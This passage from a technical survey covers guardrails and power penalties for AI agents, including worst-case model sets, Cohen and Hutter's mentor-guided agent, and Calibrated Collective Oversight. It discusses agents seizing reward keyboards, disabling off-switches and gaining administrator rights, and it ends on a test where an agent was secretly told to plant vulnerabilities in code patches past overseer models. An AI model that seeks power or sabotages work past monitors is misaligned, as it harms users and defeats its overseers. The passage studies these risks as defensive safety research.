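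Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as their first open problem. Simple models can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One possible solution is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent. For actions that nobody demonstrates, the power estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

It sometimes helps to keep models that the data can't separate. Suppose that in one model a warning appears when harm occurs, and in another it appears when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, both models predict the same data, and with a small enough α both are likely to stay in the set. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm in the first model, the guardrail could reject the first attempt, before the data include any examples of tampering. The same approach could plausibly apply to an access log, which might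 list everything the agent can reach or only what its administrators have noticed.

### Calculating the posterior

No computer can update every possible world model the way the bandit agent updated its 1,024. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network in advance to approximate the posterior quickly. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data, so more powerful computers could make the guardrail safer. But more computing power would not add a missing model to the list or distinguish between models that predict the same data.

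The α rule also requires the agent to find the most alarming model in the set while deciding what to do, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. An agent trained against the guardrail might also learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is developing a system of this general kind called Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes as a safer alternative to AI agents. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes one component that proposes hypotheses and explanations, and another that estimates their probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, an article in The Logic, reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail that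 developers can attach to existing models.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how close current language models come to the consistency that such an estimator needs. The models read short records, such as an inspection log for a machine with three possible faults. In separate prompts, they estimated the probability of an outcome, the probability of each hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. The first estimate should equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the causes.

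GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to being consistent, with average gaps of about 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Where DeepSeek's answers conflicted most, its errors were mainly in the probabilities of the hidden causes, which play the same role as a posterior over world models.

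Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the correct probabilities by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An error of that size could turn a probability of 0.10 into 0.07. With α = 0.1, that would remove model C from the software agent's set and reduce the tool's estimated power from 10 to 2. Potash's questions also left out hidden causes with probabilities below 0.1, so the results don't show how well language models estimate the rare possibilities that a pessimistic estimate depends on.

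Potash found that in every model tested, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors. Measuring an inconsistency doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a guardrail could plausibly use a smaller α, which keeps more world models, whenever its own probabilities conflict.

### LawZero's 2026 guardrail

The guardrail in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, uses a single estimate of harm that approximates the average over the whole posterior, rather than searching for the worst plausible model. In that respect it resembles the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment. Unlike that guardrail, it compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

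Using log-odds makes this guardrail sensitive to changes in small probabilities. An increase from 1 to 10 per cent adds 2.4 to the log-odds, slightly more than an increase from 10 to 50 per cent. Suppose the harmful event is the software agent obtaining administrator rights, with a probability of 1 per cent if it does nothing and 10 per cent if it uses the tool. A guardrail with a limit of 2 would block the tool, even though the tool is the better choice by average estimated power.

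The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that would cause harm despite the guardrail, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training doesn't make them much more common. The theorem measures harm using the posterior, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The paper also warns that many answers, each acceptable alone, could add up to a large effect, so a limit on each answer isn't enough. Similarly, a limit on each step wouldn't be enough for an agent that gains a little access at a time.

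One of the paper's examples of a harmful event is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources beyond a set threshold in one actor, possibly the AI system itself. This is close to power, but the event either happens or doesn't, so it doesn't distinguish an actor just over the threshold from one with a hundred times as much. It also leaves out access that the agent could use but hasn't. Designers could define the event as the agent's power exceeding a threshold, but they would then need a way to calculate power in each model.

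### Calculating power in each model

Predicting harm takes one forecast per model, but estimating power requires solving a planning problem for every auxiliary goal in every model. As with ensembles, this is because averaging the models first can hide the agent's power. With 30 goals and the 693 models allowed in the earlier example, an agent would have to solve 20,790 planning problems for each action it considers.

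If the search misses the best policy, the guarantee no longer covers the agent's real power, because the agent will have underestimated its power in the true model even if that model is in the set. Using an upper bound on power within each model would solve this, but it would also make the agent more overcautious.

The models must also predict what untried actions would do. In their examples, Bengio and colleagues describe a model as a distribution over the data that a particular policy produces, and they derive an action's effects from the cases in which the agent takes it. If the policy never takes that action, the model gives no prediction for it. A model that describes only the software agent's records from running its familiar script therefore gives no estimate of the unfamiliar tool's power until a designer specifies what the tool might do.

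## Worst-case model sets

Designers who list what an untried tool might do often have no good way to decide how probable each possibility is. Worst-case methods don't need these probabilities, because they judge each action by its result in the worst of the world models that are still possible. These models form the model set, which many papers call the uncertainty set.

If the software agent's model set contains A, B and C, the familiar script scores higher than the unfamiliar tool (4.7 versus −1), however improbable C is. The maximum rule for ensembles gives the same result.

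### Robust Markov decision processes

Most of the theory of worst-case model sets is about reward. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition functions instead of one. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever transition function in the set is worst for that policy. Iyengar (*Robust dynamic programming*, 2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*) showed how to do this efficiently. They wanted a robust method because small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make an apparently optimal policy perform badly.

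Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the designers consider possible after action a in state s. The robust value of a state then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The minimum is the inner worst case, which researchers often picture as an adversary who sees the agent's action and then picks the most damaging distribution. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 10, 4 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average value is 6.2. If the adversary may move up to 0.1 of the probability, it shifts 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the average to 5.2. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every state and action until the values converge.

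The extra computation can be modest. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that if the set is a short list of K scenarios for each state and action, the computation grows by a factor of K.

Iyengar also measured how robustness affects reward, using randomly generated problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue. With model sets built for 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary ones if the estimated model was correct, but their worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. The test problems were small and did not involve power.

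### Treating each state separately

The equation for V handles one state at a time, which is valid only if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. This condition is called rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without it, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on all such problems. In his proof, to delay the agent's reward as long as possible, the adversary has to find a route that visits every state exactly once, which is known to be a hard problem.

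Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give another proof of this hardness and note that rectangular sets have a reputation for being too conservative. This is because treating linked uncertainties as separate adds models that nobody considers possible. Suppose a robot visits two depots to collect a parcel from each, knowing that one is closed but not which. It collects one parcel in either model. But a rectangular set lets an adversary choose separately for each depot and close both, so the robot collects none.

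Even a known probability can become uncertain in this way. Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. But an adversary who can use one mix for the announcement and another for the reveal can make it anything from 1/9 to 1.

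The same problem can inflate an estimate of power. In the earlier example of two doors, one of which is permanently locked, the agent can't reach the room in either model. A rectangular set must also include a model that combines the open first door with the open second door, and in that model the agent can reach the room.

Grand-Clément describes a compromise called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the world departs from a reference model at most k times. If both doors are locked in the reference model and k is 1, the adversary can open one of them, but the agent still can't reach the room.

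Rectangular sets can also remove the benefit of learning. Another of Grand-Clément's examples works like the vault that locks itself again after each press, with two models that differ in which action brings the reward. If the true model is fixed, one guess is enough to identify the right action. With γ = 0.9, learning this way has a value of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for guessing at random forever. If the adversary can switch models between visits, the agent learns nothing from the first result and can't do better than guess at random.

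### Reversing the worst case for power

For power, the worst case is the model in which the agent could achieve the most, so the inner minimum becomes a maximum. The pessimistic value of an auxiliary goal R is

$$U_R(s) = \max_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma U_R(s')\right]$$

In the example with three next states, this calculation moves 0.1 of the probability from the worst state to the best and gives 7.2 instead of 5.2. Iyengar calls the result the optimistic value and uses it as an upper limit on performance. Grand-Clément observes that when the set is rectangular, finding this value is an ordinary planning problem in which the agent chooses both the action and the next-state distribution.

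As with the upper confidence bound, the average of U_R over the goals is at least the agent's true power if the true model is in the set. The proof applies to power itself, including for agents that learn, but only when the measure is built from rewards.

With a short list of models such as A, B and C, designers can calculate power in each model separately, as they would for an ensemble, and take the highest result. This avoids invented combinations of the models.

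### Sets of probabilities

Averaging needs a probability for each model, and a full worst case uses none. Imprecise probability falls between the two by representing belief as a set of probability distributions, so a designer can put C's probability between 2 and 40 per cent without choosing an exact number. The urn is a version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg used in 1961 to question whether people assign exact probabilities to everything. One common rule, which Iyengar adopts from economics, is to find each action's lowest expected value across the set of distributions, then choose the action for which that value is highest.

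Suppose the software agent's designers use that range for C and keep A twice as probable as B. Both actions score lowest when C has a probability of 40 per cent. The tool's average power is then 4.8 and its score is 4.2, while the script scores 4.84, so the agent runs the script. If the upper limit for C were 30 per cent, the agent would use the tool, which would score 5.07 to the script's 4.86. The designers no longer need an exact probability for C, but the decision still depends on the upper limit they choose.

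Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, develops this approach for agents that learn. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one might require every second digit in a sequence to be zero and leave the others open. The agent then plans for the worst sequence that fits the hypothesis.

When an agent updates each distribution in a set on new evidence, a plan that was best at the start can look like a mistake. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this problem by tracking the value the plan would have achieved if the evidence had been different.

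Like a robust decision process, an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the lowest reward its hypothesis allows. A power estimate would instead use the highest power the hypothesis allows. Designers could then state what they know about a tool, such as that it has no network access, and leave the rest unspecified. This extension is plausible but untested.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a posterior with a worst case. The agent's world models can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so the theory doesn't assume that the agent ever returns to the same state.

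At each step, the agent ranks its models from most to least probable and adds them to a set until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. The α rule instead drops any model that is too improbable compared with those ranked above it. The agent then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is as high as possible:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

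Here ℳ^β is the set and V^π_ν is the value of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the set bigger and the agent more cautious.

An agent that expects the worst from anything new will explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also keeps a posterior over what the mentor's policy might be. Before each action, it does the following:

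1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
2. It calculates its own pessimistic value, which is the worst-case value of its best policy.
3. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value exceeds its own by more than a random positive amount, or if its own pessimistic value is zero.

Suppose the sampled mentor would achieve 0.8, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.5, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then asks for help with probability 0.15.

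### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. They assume that the true world and the true mentor policy are on the agent's lists, and that the true reward never falls below some small positive number.

The proof works because models that keep making wrong predictions lose probability, so the models left in the set eventually predict the results of the agent's actual actions correctly. If the mentor's policy still looked better in some plausible model, the agent would keep asking for help and learn how the mentor's actions turn out. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then rise to its true value, and the agent would either copy the mentor or find something better.

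The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

These results don't establish how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that no general bound on lost reward is possible when some mistakes are irreversible. The agent is also an idealisation, because a computer could run it only with very simple model classes.

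### Events that have never happened

The second main theorem is more relevant to power. It applies to any event that a program simple enough for the agent's class of models could recognise from the history so far and the agent's next action. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes the event by its own choice before the mentor has caused it. The designers don't have to specify the event or even think of it.

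For each event E, the proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can distinguish the two models before E happens, so their relative probabilities stay fixed until then. As long as the second model is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any action with a worst-case value above zero, and if there isn't one, it lets the mentor decide.

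The agent can cause E only if the twin drops out of the set. By the same kind of argument as for the α rule, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability. If the prior is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action. This would raise the probability of the true model and its twin together, so a lower β would be enough.

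Gaining administrator rights for the first time could be an event of this kind. The theorem would then restrict the agent's power without anyone having to measure it. This works better when a program can easily recognise the event. It is easy to describe the agent logging in as administrator, but a program that recognises the agent typing the correct password has to contain that password. If the prior favours simple models, the twin built from that program has a lower prior and needs a β closer to 1.

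The protection also applies only to actions that have never been taken before. Once the mentor has used administrator rights, the theorem no longer covers the agent's use of them. Using a harmless new tool is also unprecedented, so an agent cautious enough to avoid a dangerous new tool may wait for its mentor to try the harmless one first.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case power

Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about reward but is not penalized for power. In the three-model example, using the tool gives a reward of 8 and using the script gives 5 in every model. If it considered only these models, the agent would use the tool for any value of β, even though the tool might effectively give it administrator rights.

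Pessimism about reward can indirectly discourage power-seeking. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on the number typed into a certain keyboard. If reward depends on the number, the agent could gain by seizing the keyboard, and keeping it might require control over much else. If both models are in the set, seizing the keyboard is worth no more in the worst case than when reward depends on satisfaction. This argument is informal, and it works only if the set contains a model in which the agent doesn't gain by seizing power.

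A more direct approach is to apply the β rule to reward minus the power penalty. For the software agent, this gives:

| β | Models in the set | Tool's worst score | Script's worst score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | A | 8 | 5 | Tool |
| 0.6 to just under 0.9 | A and B | 7 | 4.8 | Tool |
| 0.9 or more | A, B and C | −1 | 4.7 | Script |

With β = 0.85, A and B cover enough probability that the set excludes C, but with β = 0.95 it includes C. As with the α rule, keeping C in the set permanently requires more caution than including it at the start. If C is true, a 95 per cent guarantee that it stays in the set requires β to be at least 0.995.

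The table uses one worst case for the whole score. Designers could instead take the lowest reward and the highest power separately. In symbols, where r_i is the reward in model i and c_i is the power above the level of doing nothing, the two rules are

$$\min_i\,(r_i - \lambda c_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_i r_i \;-\; \lambda \max_i c_i$$

The separate rule's score is never higher than the joint rule's. The two scores agree in the table because the rewards are certain, but they can disagree when reward and power rise together. Suppose the tool earns 8 in A, 9 in B and 14 in C, because more access helps it do the job. After the penalty, it scores 8, 8 and 5, which beats the script in every model, so the joint rule chooses the tool. The separate rule subtracts the power penalty in C from the reward in A, which gives the tool a score of 8 − 9 = −1, and rejects the better action.

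The joint rule has the opposite weakness, because the power a tool adds may not affect its worst score at all. Suppose two tools both earn 5 in model A, where neither adds any power, and 15 in model C, where the first adds no power and the second adds 9 units. The second tool scores 6 in C, so both tools have a worst score of 5, from model A. The agent has no reason to prefer the first tool, and would choose the second if it earned 5.1 in A. The separate rule scores the first tool at 5 and the second at −4.

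The separate rule is also easier to compute over many steps. Designers can first calculate an upper bound on power in every state, then subtract the resulting penalty from the reward and solve an ordinary robust decision process. The joint rule is harder to split into these two stages, because power in one state depends on the transitions in all the states the agent could reach from it. A designer whose main concern is power therefore has two reasons to choose the separate rule, although it will sometimes reject an action that is best in every model.

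### When one extreme model decides everything

A worst case over the full set has the same weakness as the maximum rule for ensembles, because one absurd model can determine the result. If someone adds a model D in which using the tool gives the agent 1,000 units of power, the tool's worst score falls from −1 to −991 and stays there unless the evidence rules out D.

An extreme model can also hide a real difference between actions. Suppose that in D, running the script gives the agent 1,000 units of power too. The tool's worst score is then 8 − 999 = −991 and the script's is 5 − 999 = −994. If the agent can do nothing for a score of 0, it does nothing. If it has to choose one of the two, it uses the tool, because D determines both worst scores and the agent ignores C, which gave it a good reason to prefer the script.

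Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. The β rule is one response, since it leaves out D if more probable models already cover enough of the posterior. But it also leaves out true models with low probabilities. If an absurd model and an accurate warning have the same probability, no value of β can exclude the first and keep the second.

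The shape of the set also matters. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving each transition probability its own range, because this represents statistical uncertainty poorly and can lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets based on how well each distribution fits the data as a whole, which prevent an adversary from pushing every probability to its limit at once.

### When the truth is outside the set

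A worst-case guarantee applies only to models in the set. Grand-Clément states that when the set is built from random data, the policy is at least as likely to achieve its guaranteed worst-case reward as the set is to contain the true model. The same reasoning applies to an upper bound on power.

Cohen and Hutter make their assumption easier to satisfy by allowing a very large class of models, such as every model that a program could run within certain time and memory limits. The size of this class is one reason the agent is impossible to run in practice. A larger class would also not help if β then removed the true model.

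Even standard statistical sets can exclude the possibility that matters most. In the earlier login example, the agent's records contain 10,000 failures and no successes. Iyengar measures the distance from a candidate distribution to the observed frequencies using relative entropy, which is infinite for any distribution that gives success a positive probability. Every model in the set therefore gives a successful login zero probability, whatever confidence level the designers choose.

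Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a set based on relative entropy in the other direction, which contains every distribution under which the data are reasonably likely. With the usual large-sample approximation and 95 per cent confidence, this set allows a success probability of up to about 0.019 per cent per attempt. Over another 10,000 attempts, that gives the agent an 85 per cent chance of gaining administrator rights. The earlier set gives it no chance, even though it uses the same records and a closely related formula.

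This calculation treats every login attempt as the same action. If each password is a separate action, the records contain no data about passwords that haven't been tried. The second kind of set then includes every distribution over the outcomes the designers have listed. If administrator access is one of those outcomes, the worst case is that the next password works.

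## Turning an uncertain estimate into a penalty or a limit

In the login example, the highest estimate of the agent's power assumes that the next password works, although it almost certainly won't. How such a large but doubtful estimate affects the agent's behavior depends on whether it is used in a penalty, a cap or a veto. A penalty subtracts λ times the estimated power from the reward. A cap lets the agent seek the highest reward among plans whose estimated power stays within a limit. A veto doesn't change how the agent plans but blocks any proposed action whose estimate is above a threshold, as the guardrail did in the exploding-bandit experiment.

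### Penalty, cap and veto

The table shows how the software agent would respond to different rewards and estimates for the unfamiliar tool. The script still earns 5 and adds at most 0.3 units of power. The penalty weight λ is 1, and the cap and the veto both allow a rise of up to 3 units.

| Tool's reward | Highest estimated rise in power | Penalty | Cap | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | Script | Script | Blocks the tool |
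| 20 | 9 | Tool | Script | Blocks the tool |
| 20 | 999 | Script | Script | Blocks the tool |
| 6 | 2.9 | Script | Tool | Allows the tool |

A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on any finite amount of power. This is a serious weakness, because designers penalise power in case the reward is wrong, and a mistaken reward can be very large. A cap avoids this problem because it applies however large the reward is. But it does not discourage the agent from gaining power below the limit, so in the last row the agent takes on 2.9 units of power for one extra unit of reward.

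Caps and vetoes treat estimates of 9 and 999 alike, so a world model that gives an absurdly high estimate affects the decision no more than one that gives an alarming estimate. But they are very sensitive near the limit. With a limit of 3, raising the estimate from 2.9 to 3.1 rules the tool out completely, whereas the penalty grows by only 0.2.

Caps and vetoes have different effects on longer plans. Suppose the quickest way to move a database uses the tool at the third step. An agent planning under a cap sees this in advance and chooses another route, while an agent facing a veto may complete two steps and then get stuck with the database half moved. A veto on single actions also allows three actions that add 2 units each, which a cap of 3 on the whole plan would reject. But designers can add a veto even to an agent whose planning they can't change.

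### Taking differences within each model

A penalty or limit on the rise in power needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose an action leaves the agent's power unchanged from what it would be if the agent did nothing, at 1 in one world model and 10 in another. If the agent subtracts the lowest power after doing nothing from the highest power after acting, it still calculates a rise of 10 − 1 = 9. With λ = 1, the penalty for this false rise would stop it from doing a harmless job worth 8.

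The solution is to calculate the difference within each model and only then take the worst case. If P_i(a) is the agent's power in model i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

$$\max_i\,[P_i(a)-P_i(\varnothing)] \;\le\; \max_i P_i(a) - \min_i P_i(\varnothing)$$

In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 9. If the true model is in the set, both sides are at least the true rise in power, so the smaller figure gives the same protection. A designer who has only separate confidence bounds must use the larger figure, because the bounds don't show which values occur together.

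Subtracting the highest baseline from the highest result isn't safe. If doing nothing leaves power at 10 in the first model and 1 in the second, and the action leaves it at 10 in the first and 9 in the second, that method gives 0 even though the action adds 8 in the second model.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied the same problem for reward. In their example, a new policy earns 11 under one model and −9 under another, while the existing policy earns 10 and −10, so the new policy is better by 1 under both models. A standard test still rejects it because the test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the existing policy's best, 10. Even the existing policy can fail this test against itself when uncertainty is large.

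Taking differences first is easy with a short list of models. Petrik and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for reward when the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can vary separately for each state and action. Their practical algorithm assumes that the agent knows exactly what happens under the existing policy, partly because companies usually collect their data by running that policy. In simulations of website customers and battery trading, the algorithm generally improved on the existing policy more than the standard test did.

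That shortcut is much less convincing for power, because records of an agent doing nothing show what happens while it does nothing, but its power afterwards depends on everything it could then do.

They also show that choosing at random can improve the worst case. Suppose one tool adds 10 units of power in model 1 and none in model 2, and another does the reverse. Each tool has a worst case of 10 units, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives an expected rise of 5 in both models. This helps little if the gain in power is irreversible, because the agent still has an even chance of gaining all 10 units.

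Averaging before taking differences causes the opposite problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation (AUP) to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The penalty compares the average value of each auxiliary goal before and after an action. Suppose the agent thinks its off-switch is equally likely to be connected or disconnected, and an action would disconnect it if it is connected and connect it if it is not. The average chance that the switch works is one half before and after, so the penalty is zero, even though in either state the action changes whether people can turn the agent off.

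### Uncertainty about the baseline

Taking differences within each model doesn't remove real uncertainty about what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose an agent has temporary administrator rights, worth 10 units of power. In one model, its supervisors will revoke them tonight, leaving it with 1 unit. In the other, they have forgotten to, so the agent will keep the rights. If the agent asks to keep them and the supervisors agree, the request adds 9 units in the first model and none in the second. The worst-case penalty is therefore 9, which is justified here.

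Designers must also choose what "doing nothing" means, and Turner and colleagues compare three options. Comparing with the starting state penalises the agent for ordinary changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which at each step compares acting with doing nothing from the current situation.

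The stepwise baseline has a drawback for power because it penalizes the agent for gaining access but not for keeping it. If gaining administrator rights brings a one-time penalty of 9 and adds 1 unit of reward to every later task, the added reward offsets the penalty after nine tasks. A cap on total power would continue to apply, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action. In the example where power is 10 in one model whatever the agent does, a cap of 5 rules out every action, including doing nothing.

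Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway. They also point out that a stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind would knock over a vase if the door stayed open. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

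In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a different future from doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular sequences of events, which would average out disturbances the agent didn't cause. They knew of no method that did this. Power measures based on expected values already average over chance within each model, although they can still register many trivial changes.

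### Gains and losses

AUP charges for losses of ability as well as gains, which complicates the use of pessimistic estimates. Suppose doing nothing leaves power at 10 and an action would really reduce it to 4. If the agent's high estimate of power after the action is 9, it pays for a change of 1 instead of 6. An overestimate is cautious about gains but can hide losses. The cautious charge for a change in either direction is the largest absolute difference within any model:

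$$\max_i\,|P_i(a)-P_i(\varnothing)|$$

Penalizing losses of power discourages an agent from breaking equipment or shutting itself down for no reason, but it can also discourage the agent from giving up dangerous access. For example, logging out of an administrator account might reduce its power from 10 to 1, for a penalty of 9. A designer who cares only about limiting power could penalize gains alone. The agent would still be penalized for disabling an off-switch, which increases its power.

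An agent can lose power as a normal part of finishing a task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for this loss was exactly λ and the reward was 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished a task by reaching the goal.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Designers can choose λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Turner and colleagues' gridworld results gave this method some support. But there may be no safe range of values, and even if there is one, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) warns that designers might spend a million steps lowering λ while the agent does nothing, then skip over it in a single step.

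Lowering λ in smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a modest plan with a reward of 6 and a power of 3, or carry out an ambitious plan with a reward of 30 and a power of 10. The modest plan beats doing nothing only when λ is below 2, but the ambitious plan is the best choice whenever λ is below 3, so no value of λ selects the modest plan. A cap on power anywhere from 3 to just below 10 would select it.

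Lindner and colleagues note that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which a penalised problem has the same solution as one with a limit. No such weight exists for the modest plan. *Low impact agency* (2023) still describes turning an impact penalty into a satisfactory constraint as an open problem, even when the penalty is correct.

Tuning can also undo pessimism. If a method makes every power estimate ten times too high, designers who lower the penalty weight λ until the agent is useful will cut it to a tenth, and the agent will make the same choices as before. Pessimism changes the result only if it raises some estimates more than others.

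Nayebi avoids tuning by giving low impact a weight so large that the task reward can't outweigh it. If the task reward lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest penalty that counts is 0.01, the weight on impact must be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task. This would be extremely restrictive when combined with a worst-case power estimate. The familiar script adds 0.3 units of power in model C, so a weight of 2,000 would turn its reward of 5 into a score of −595.

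### Adjusting caution after each loss

In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) instead adjust the agent's caution according to how its decisions turn out. A single setting controls how cautious the agent is. After each decision, the agent observes a loss between 0 and 1. It becomes more cautious if the loss is above a target and less cautious if the loss is below it.

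The method doesn't need an accurate world model, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It does require the agent to have a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within a fixed number of steps. This condition is called "eventually safe". The guarantee doesn't cover how much reward the agent will earn.

They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area, using a recording of real pedestrians. The setting controlled how strongly the robot avoided people. When the setting was adjusted fast enough, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the slowest adjustment speed shown, it collided. A robot that ignored people took 9 seconds and also collided, while a permanently cautious one never arrived. With a method that calibrated predictions of where people would go, the robot took at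 least 25 seconds, and the method didn't prevent collisions.

The same rule can adjust a limit instead of a penalty. Lekeufack and colleagues describe an agent that maximises predicted reward while keeping its predicted loss below a changing limit, and switches to a known safe decision if the limit becomes strict enough. Both forms rely on losses that the agent can observe.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

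Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine this rule with a penalty based on AUP. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or any other function that gives an action a number. At each step:

1. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline action a₀, and gives each a utility U.
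2. Each overseer i gives every action a score q_i. The penalty Δ(a) is the total absolute difference between an action's scores and the baseline's, Σ|q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ_tΔ(a), choosing the baseline if there is a tie.
4. The agent observes the loss ℓ_t and updates the penalty weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the target loss rate and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 such steps to cancel one violation.

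The guarantee is

$$\text{average loss over the first } n \text{ steps} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0 + \eta}{n\,\eta}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the baseline in every situation. The proof adds up the updates. Every loss above the target pushes λ up, so total losses can run far above the target only if λ ends up very high. But once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, and λ starts to fall. It can therefore never rise more than one step above λ̄.

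If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the bound after 300 steps is 5 per cent plus about 3.7 per cent. The extra term shrinks over time, but it can be very large if the overseers barely notice a harmful action. Suppose such an action has a utility 1 higher than the baseline's and a penalty of 0.001. The agent prefers the baseline only once λ reaches 1,000, which could take about 3,500 violations in a row. If the penalty is zero, no λ is high enough, so the theorem requires every action other than the baseline to have a positive penalty.

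Overseers could in principle include power estimates from different world models. CCO would then correctly compare each action with the baseline within each model, but it would add up the differences instead of taking the largest. For the unfamiliar tool, the differences in A, B and C are 0, 1 and 9, so the penalty is 10. For the script, the differences add up to 0.5. Nobody has tested this version. Doubling every estimate would make little difference in the long run, because the controller would settle on a λ about half as large.

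### Tests on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which ask for fixes to real software problems. For each task, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half of the tasks, the experimenters secretly told the agent to put a security vulnerability into the most thorough patch. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers scored each patch, and each overseer saw the patch and four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch, which was never sabotaged, was the baseline.

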